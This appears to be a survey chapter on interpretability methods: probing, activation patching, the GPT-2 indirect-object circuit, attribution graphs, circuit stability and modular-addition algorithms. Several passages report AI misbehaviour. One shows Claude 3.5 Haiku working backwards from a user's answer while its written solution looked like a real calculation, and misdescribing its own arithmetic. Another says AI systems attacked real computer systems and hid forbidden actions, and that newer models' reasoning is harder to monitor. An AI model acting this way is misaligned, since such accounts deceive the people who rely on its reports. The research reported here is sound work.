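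Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe found the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases. This figure is hard to interpret, because a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and a probe that finds the link half of the time will match in 50 per cent of cases even if the two are unrelated. The models' overall scores also varied too little to reveal a weak relationship. The results are a good reason not to use probe scores to rank models, but they don't show that any particular model ignores syntax.

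In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 logic problems labelled deductive, 250 science questions labelled inductive, and 250 questions about the best explanation for two observations, labelled abductive. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 predicted the correct label every time. But each type of question came from a different benchmark, so the probe could have recognised the benchmark from its wording or format.

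They then used regression to remove from the hidden states whatever the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length could predict. The probe's accuracy fell from 100 to 33.5 per cent, about the same as guessing. They conclude that the probe detected only format. This conclusion is too strong, because the benchmark and the type of reasoning are the same label in this dataset, so removing one removes the other. Accuracy would have fallen even if the model had a separate mechanism for each type of reasoning.

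Their intervention is more informative. They pushed the hidden states from one type of reasoning towards another and compared the effect with that of 20 random directions of equal size. Five of the random directions did at least as well (p = 0.286). This gives no sign that the model uses the direction, though a comparison with only 20 random directions could miss a weak effect. A better dataset would include all three types of reasoning in the same format and on the same subjects, which is easier with generated problems.

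### Do hidden states know more than the output shows?

A model can also give a wrong answer while its hidden states contain the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trains a linear probe on the final layer in cases where the model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. The probe found the correct value 73.9 per cent of the time. The model computes its output from this layer, so in those cases the information was there in a readable form, but the model did not convert it into the right answer.

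Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tried to use such information to choose better answers. For 50 questions, they recorded the hidden state after each right and wrong answer and averaged the differences. They then scored answers to new questions by how far the hidden state lay along this direction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, five models chose the right answer 28.7 to 39.5 per cent of the time when answers were scored by probability, and 72.1 to 81.2 per cent of the time with the new score. In a test of single answers to factual questions, the new score ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 69.3 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent for probability.

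These results do not establish that the models represented which answers were correct. The new method learned from 50 labelled examples, while the comparison method used none. Right and wrong answers in a benchmark may differ in style, so the new method could have learned to recognise style instead. A direction learned from one set of science questions also worked on similar questions but not on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues think models represent different kinds of correctness separately, but recognising each benchmark's style would produce the same pattern. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would help distinguish these explanations.

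### A dead salmon in BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a BERT with random parameters. The model processed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and the researchers averaged its hidden states over each sentence. In each layer, they tested whether the main directions of variation correlated with the sentiment of the review. Several did at the 5 per cent level, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

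Suppose someone tests six directions in each of 12 layers, which makes 72 tests. If no direction has anything to do with sentiment, each test still has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, so on average

$$72 \times 0.05 = 3.6$$

tests will look significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{72}$, or about 97.5 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests and accept only results with p below about 0.0007.

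The probe's success needs a different explanation. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so the average hidden state reveals something about which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment. The probe found real information, but the network had not learned anything about sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore distinguishes four kinds of failure:

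- **Estimation error:** the result depends on chance, for example on the random seed or on uncorrected multiple tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly, as when a linear probe looks for a nonlinear code.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** a study measures one thing and reports another, such as measuring whether a property is readable and claiming that the network computes it.

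The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems, because more data of the same kind cannot solve it. In its example, a network has two internal nodes, A and B, which both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output stays correct when either node alone is set to 0, so an explanation that includes only A fits as well as one that includes only B. Studies of circuits have the same problem. Setting either node to 1 when the input is 0 reveals that node's influence, because the output changes to 1. Erasing a property from one place can mislead in the same way, since a second copy may keep the output unchanged even if the model normally uses both.

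### Testing against randomized networks

To guard against results like the one from random BERT, the paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomized networks. If $T$ is the score on the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores on $B$ randomized ones, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 randomized networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. This turns the random-network baseline into a formal test.

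On sentiment in film reviews, probes of every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes of the randomized networks. On parts of speech, only probes of the middle layers beat the randomized networks significantly. Much of the information is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers, so a trained layer can contain it even if its probe does no better than one of a random network. The test measures what training added, and with 1,000 sentences it may miss a modest improvement. The trained network's advantage on sentiment was growing in the later layers.

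As with the ELMo and GPT-2 baselines, what the comparison shows depends on which parts of the model are randomized. An experiment on place names kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomized only the layers above them. A linear probe on the embeddings alone predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 after the randomized layers but rose slightly after the trained layers, and by the final layers the difference between the trained and randomized networks was highly significant. The trained layers therefore added some geographical information that a linear probe could read, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

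## How do case studies of circuits find a mechanism, and do their results repeat?

Circuit studies use a procedure similar to those in neuroscience. Researchers choose one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and record the activity of the model's components during that behaviour. They then disable or replace components to find out which ones matter, and assemble those into a circuit.

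### The effect of replacing one activation

The crudest way to disable a component is to set its output to zero. This can disrupt the model for the wrong reason, because later components may depend on the output's usual average, which is rarely zero. Mean ablation therefore replaces the output with its average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces it with the component's activation on one other input, usually a corrupted version of the first. The patching effect of component $e$ is

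$$S(e) = Y\big(x, a_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, a_e(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the corrupted one, and $a_e$ is the component's activation on the input in brackets. $Y$ is the model's score when it reads $x$ and the component has that activation. The second term is simply the model's normal score.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A suitable score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the number the model assigns to a token before softmax turns it into a probability. If the score is 3.5, the model gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John". A researcher then runs the model on "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", saves the output of one attention head, and uses it to replace that head's output in the first run.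 If the score falls to 2.0, the patching effect is 2.0 − 3.5 = −1.5, so the head normally supports the right answer. If the score rises to 4.0, the effect is +0.5, so the head normally works against the right answer.

The corrupted sentence determines what the effect measures. Here both sentences have the same grammar, so the patched head still carries the information that a name should come next, but no longer that "John" appears twice.

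A head can influence the output directly or by changing what later heads do. Researchers can separate these influences with path patching, which replaces the head's activation only along chosen connections, such as the direct one to the output.

### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object, the person who receives something. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The test sentences were made from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple algorithm solves the task: find all the names, discard any that appear more than once, and output the one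 that is left.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the direct path from each head to the output at the last word, "to". Three heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly supported the right name, and two later heads worked against it. The three helpful heads, which the researchers called Name Mover Heads, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with below 20 per cent for an average head.

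The next question was why these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Patching the paths into their queries revealed four S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John). With all four patched, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-Inhibition Heads mostly attend to the second "John" and send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. The position signal has the larger effect.

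The position signal comes from earlier heads that are active at the second "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the score fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the fall was less than 8 per cent as large. The earlier heads therefore mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, not the name itself.

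The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Where it is active | What it attends to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | "went" | The first "John" | Copy information about "John" to the next word |
| Duplicate Token Heads | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction Heads | The second "John" | "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
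| S-Inhibition Heads | "to" | The second "John" | Turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | "to" | "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | "to" | Varies | Copy the right name if the Name Movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues discovered the last group by accident. They disabled all three Name Movers to check that they had not missed any, and the score fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over the Name Movers' role. They suspect that the model learned to compensate in this way from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This compensation is a problem for patching because a component can produce most of an effect in normal use and still seem unimportant when a researcher removes it.

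### Testing whether the circuit is complete

A circuit is called faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model when everything outside it is disabled. Wang and colleagues tested this by disabling the attention heads outside their circuit, using mean ablation with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit's average score was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87 per cent of the performance. But a much smaller circuit, without the negative and backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, which shows that a faithful circuit can leave out parts that the model uses.

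Completeness is a stricter test. If circuit $C$ contains everything in model $M$ that matters for the task, then removing the same set of heads $K$ from both should have the same effect on both. For every $K$ in the circuit, the difference

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the average score. The circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or one whole group at a time, and the smaller circuit did not. They then used a search that added heads to $K$ one by one to make the difference as large as possible. This produced differences of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. The full circuit therefore still lacks something important, and the sets of heads that revealed the gap mostly had no obvious interpretation.

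Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was minimal, meaning that it contained nothing unnecessary. For every head, they found a situation in which removing it changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the original.

The circuit also predicts a mistake. If the model identifies "John" by the repetition, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one about the gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The prediction is less impressive than Gao and colleagues' prediction about closing lists because, as Wang and colleagues admit, someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

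Tracing the components by hand left gaps in the account, even though a three-step algorithm can solve the task and the model is tiny by current standards. The account leaves out the MLPs, which the researchers kept intact in all the main experiments. The model could still do the task when they disabled almost any one MLP, but it failed when they disabled every MLP after the first layer. Wang and colleagues also don't know why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do.

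### Attribution graphs

Another difficulty in larger models is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so knowing which neurons matter may not explain much. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by building a more readable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs that has 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it".

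The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt they add error nodes, which supply whatever the features do not reproduce. They also copy the attention weights from the original model and treat them as fixed. They then calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output, and remove the weak connections to produce an attribution graph for that prompt. Finally, they group related features by hand to make the graph readable.

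One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer from similar sentences, or it could first identify the state. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital and lead to "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

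The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced answers that were not capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised the sentence, this swap should not have produced California's capital.

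Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Some of their tests are also weaker than they look, because the method holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence.

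A more basic limitation is that attribution graphs treat attention as fixed. When the model finds the opposite of "small", one crucial step changes which positions the attention heads attend to, and the graph cannot show that step. In the central step of the indirect-object circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads likewise redirect the Name Movers' attention. An attribution graph for the sentence about Mary and John would leave the cause of this redirection unexplained.

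### Resampling the data

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measures how much a circuit varies with the dataset used to find it. The same researchers had already argued, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, that even random networks can yield plausible explanations. The new study tests GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: finding the indirect object, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year.

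These circuits consist of edges, the connections between components. Measuring the patching effect of every edge exactly requires separate model runs for each edge and input, so most researchers use an approximation called edge attribution patching. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, or how fast the score changes when that activation moves slightly. If the corrupted input raises an activation by 2, and the score falls by 0.5 per unit, the estimated effect is −1. A common refinement averages the gradient over several points between the original and corrupted inputs. Researchers then average the effects over a dataset and keep the strongest edges.

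In GPT-2 small, even the exact effects often had a standard deviation across inputs of about half their mean, so an edge with an average effect of 0.10 would typically vary by about 0.05. The approximate effects often had a standard deviation larger than their mean. Averaging over many inputs reduces this noise, but an edge near the cut-off can still be included in the circuit with one dataset and excluded with another.

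To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues created 100 datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats, and found a new circuit with each. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, they contain 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 different edges between them, and the index is 60/140, or about 0.43. The index is therefore lower than the percentage of shared edges might suggest. Averaged over the models and tasks, the results were:

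| Change to the data | Jaccard index | Inputs where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8 (about 89% of edges shared) on at least 100 resampled datasets. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

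The order of the rows is surprising, because resampling is supposed to imitate the variation between fresh datasets of the same size, so the first two rows should be similar. Méloux and colleagues think the general mechanism may be more robust than the individual edges, but the new datasets may also have differed in size from the resampled ones. The last row is not fully comparable either, because they did not paraphrase the prompts for verb agreement.

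The settings of the method mattered even more. On the date task in the instruction-trained Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. Both disagreed with the model on about 20 per cent of inputs, but they shared only three of a possible 10 edges, which gives an index of 0.086. Because the circuits differed in size, the index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger had contained all of the smaller.

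The overlap was just as low on the indirect-object task, where one circuit shared only one edge with the median circuit. But all seven circuits compared failed to match the model on at least 69 per cent of inputs, and there is no particular reason to expect circuits that do not reproduce a behaviour to resemble each other, so this result is weaker evidence of instability.

These results apply to one family of automatic methods. Wang and colleagues assembled their circuit by hand from whole attention heads, and the study did not repeat that procedure. Méloux and colleagues expect similar problems wherever researchers average noisy effects and then apply a cut-off. They also note that the index counts every edge equally, so the important edges could stay the same while less important ones change.

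### Several mechanisms within one task

Resampling keeps the type of sentence the same. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the sentence type in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* to test whether a model handles every version of a task the same way. They created 32 variants of four tasks: finding the indirect object, adding numbers, completing a repeated sequence, and recalling which object is in which box. One variant of the indirect-object task has three people instead of two, and others change the grammar or replace names with single letters.

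In GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found a circuit for each variant that the model could do well enough. They then tested whether each circuit also worked on other variants, using a faithfulness score that is 1 for the full model and 0 when the whole circuit is disabled. A transfer counted as a failure only if the circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than random variation between test sets would explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither.

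In the box task with a Qwen model, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Both performance and the overlap between circuits fell gradually as the positions got further apart. This looks more like a set of partly shared mechanisms than a switch from one mechanism to another.

When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other. A circuit for three people might include everything needed for two. Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions are therefore strong evidence of different mechanisms. The overall proportions mostly reflect the box task, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. Every pair of sequence variants transferred both ways, and no pair of addition variants failed in both directions. The indirect-object variants transferred less well. None of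 their seven pairs transferred in both directions in GPT-2 small, the model that Wang and colleagues studied, so the circuit Wang and colleagues found may describe how the model handles their templates rather than how it finds indirect objects in general.

The usual test of faithfulness does not reveal this problem. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box questions in equal parts and found a single circuit for the mixture in a Llama model:

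| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The combined circuit was largely two circuits put together. Fifteen per cent of its edges appeared only in the addition circuit, and 55 per cent only in the box circuit. A researcher who thought of the mixture as one task could not have learned this from the scores, which make the combined circuit look like a good explanation of both tasks.

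Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples before looking for circuits. Their method measures the effect of each edge on each example, groups examples with similar patterns, and finds a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ, which further tests have to confirm.

In their results, circuits that transferred in both directions had a median Jaccard index of only 0.54, close to the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found after resampling. So two circuits can work on each other's inputs even if they differ in many edges. Low overlap is a good reason to distrust a detailed list of components, but it does not show that the model uses a different mechanism.

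### What a case study can find

Wang and colleagues defend studying a single behaviour in a single model by comparing it to the use of model organisms in biology, where research on one species often leads to discoveries about others. They also examined GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family, with mixed results. It too has a small number of heads that directly affect the choice of name, but some of them attend to neither of the two names.

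A better argument for case studies is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody was looking for. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for a chosen word at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found such planning in only about half the poems they examined, either because their features did not capture it or because the model does not always plan.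 To find this mechanism with a probe, researchers would have had to guess that the model plans a rhyme and stores the plan at the line break.

To add 36 and 59, the same model combines the results of different pathways. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, and another works out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model generated a description of the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. Features for adding 6 and 9 were also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication, 1995, follows from the volume number and the year the journal began. Replacing them with features for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998, as expected if the model used the same addition table in both places.

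These examples rely on interventions, so they provide direct evidence about causes. Much of the criticism about unstable circuits does not apply to them, because the claims they support are narrower. If replacing Texas with California changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the model uses the state to answer that prompt, even if another dataset or method would produce a different list of edges. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs for this reason. The examples were chosen because the method succeeded, so they do not show how often the model works this way.

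Case studies can also examine deployed models. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to calculate the cosine of a large number, and the prompt included an answer that the user had supposedly worked out by hand. The model's written solution looked like a calculation, but the graph suggested that it had worked backwards from the user's answer. When the researchers changed that answer, the solution consistently ended at the new one. When asked for the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested. Studying a small transformer trained on generated problems could not have shown that a deployed model sometimes works backwards from a user's answer.

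### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from explaining whole models in this way. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the team used to aim mainly to fully understand a model's mechanisms by breaking the model into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. Over the past year, it has increasingly favoured work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

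One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for catching problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic therefore wants tools that inspect activations directly while a model runs.

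Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigating such incidents often depends on finding out why the model acted as it did. Lindsey also writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while methods that translate internal activity into text have made better progress. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where the team could measure whether its work helped.

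Cammarata remains optimistic about explaining whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. When Cammarata and Olah worked on the original circuits in InceptionV1, they could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture and the tools of the time. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

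Cammarata extends the claim to most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents it as a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, researchers could trace circuits through a model's own neurons without a replacement model and its error nodes. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce a behaviour and check that the answer holds for more than one dataset.

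## What do probing and circuit analysis each reveal about the same task?

For a few small tasks, researchers have worked out in detail how a network's neurons combine to produce its answers. On these tasks, we can check what a probe would find and what it would miss. The best studied is modular addition, in which the model receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and must give the remainder after dividing their sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 7, for example, 3 + 5 gives 1.

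### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The model learned from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and answered almost all the others correctly. They found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, much as people add hours on a clock face.

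For a modulus $P$ and a whole number $k$, known as a frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. The embedding of $a$ contains $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and likewise for $b$. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the angles of the two numbers, the attention and MLP layers combine these values with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

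$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The output layer can score each candidate answer $c$ as $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ by taking a weighted sum of these two numbers. The score is highest when $c$ is the right remainder. The model does this at several frequencies and adds the scores.

Modulo 7 with $k = 1$, neighbouring numbers are about 51.4 degrees apart. The number 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97). The identities turn these into (0.62, 0.78), which is the position of 1. The scores are:

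| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

At frequency 1, the wrong answers 0 and 2 score fairly close to the right answer. Frequency 2 arranges the numbers differently around the circle and lowers those two scores. Modulo 113, the right answer would score only about 0.0015 higher than the closest wrong answer at any single frequency, so a network needs several frequencies.

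Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in the parameters. The embeddings contain only six of the 56 possible frequencies in significant amounts, and the later parts of the model use five of those six. The matrix that converts the MLP's activations into scores has only ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$ explains 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the activations along each direction. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounts for most of the activity.

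When they then removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the model's loss (its average error) rose considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the model did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. Few circuits have such good evidence that their parts are both necessary and nearly sufficient.

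Knowing the algorithm also let researchers track how it formed during training. The network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after about 10,000, a delay known as grokking. The circular algorithm formed gradually in between, while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed, and the jump came when the network lost its memorised answers.

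### What a probe for the sum would have shown

A linear probe for the remainder would be almost perfectly accurate on the MLP's activations. The model's output scores are very nearly weighted sums of those activations, so its output matrix is already such a probe. The probe's accuracy would confirm that the model adds correctly but reveal nothing about circles.

A probe placed before the MLP would be more informative. Suppose attention only adds a vector for $a$ to a vector for $b$. A linear probe would then give answer $c$ the score $g_c(a) + g_c(b)$. Over all pairs, each number appears equally often with each right answer, so the right answers would have the same average score as all answers. A probe that was always correct would score the right answers higher on average, so no linear probe could be correct on every pair. If a linear probe fails before the MLP and succeeds after it, the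 MLP has made the sum readable to a linear probe, but the probes' accuracy doesn't show how.

Probes would reveal more with better labels. Researchers could train regressions to predict $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at all 56 frequencies. These should succeed at the five frequencies that the model uses and probably do much worse at most others. That would recover a good part of the description, but researchers would first have to suspect that the model uses trigonometric functions. The choice of quantity to probe for also matters. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) points out that periodic activations somewhere in a network are not enough, because an algorithm for addition has to produce the product terms that represent $a+b$. A probe that found the circle in the embeddings would detect the representations of $a$ and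 $b$ that the model adds, but not the addition itself.

Circuit analysis depends on the choice of variables, as probing did in Othello, where the right labels were "mine" and "yours". Earlier work on modular multiplication reported that transformers use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to describing the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 has an exponent from 0 to 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and compute 3^5, which gives the correct answer of 5 modulo 7. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, multiplication becomes addition on a circle and uses few frequencies.

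### The Clock and the Pizza

One network's algorithm may not be representative of other networks that do the same task equally well. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the algorithm described above the Clock. They found a different one in similar transformers trained to add modulo 59, and named it the Pizza because it works inside the circle.

A Pizza network averages the positions of $a$ and $b$, which gives the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. These are the pairs that sum to 1 modulo 7, at frequency 1:

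| Pair | Midpoint | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | (0.81, 0.39) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | (−0.56, −0.27) | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | (0.20, 0.10) | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Some of the midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre, so the network has to ignore the sign. Absolute values are enough for this, and the neurons of an MLP can compute them easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply its inputs. The Pizza has a weakness, however. When two numbers are nearly opposite each other, like 2 and 6, their midpoint is close to the centre and its line is hard to identify. Its score is

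$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

Zhong and colleagues tested this prediction on a model whose attention was fixed to give every position the same weight. When they kept only one circle of its embeddings at a time, the Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the resulting scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, so the circles compensate for one another's weaknesses. A model with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent with three circles, and its scores depended much less on the difference between $a$ and $b$.

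They then trained many transformers that mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the learned algorithm switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and the switch came at a higher share in wider networks. All the networks in this comparison had perfect accuracy on new pairs, so neither their answers nor a probe for the sum could have shown which algorithm they used.

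These two algorithms describe only a minority of the networks. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, the embeddings formed circles in 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and in 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. In other networks, the embeddings lay along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

### Are these one algorithm or two?

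McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency similarly narrows down the candidate answers, though only approximately, and the right answer is the one that fits all the frequencies.

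McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give at least an even chance that the right answer always leads by more than a tenth of its score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, eight are enough. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm. However, networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learned every possible frequency. The researchers do not know why adding embeddings or layers reduces the number so much.

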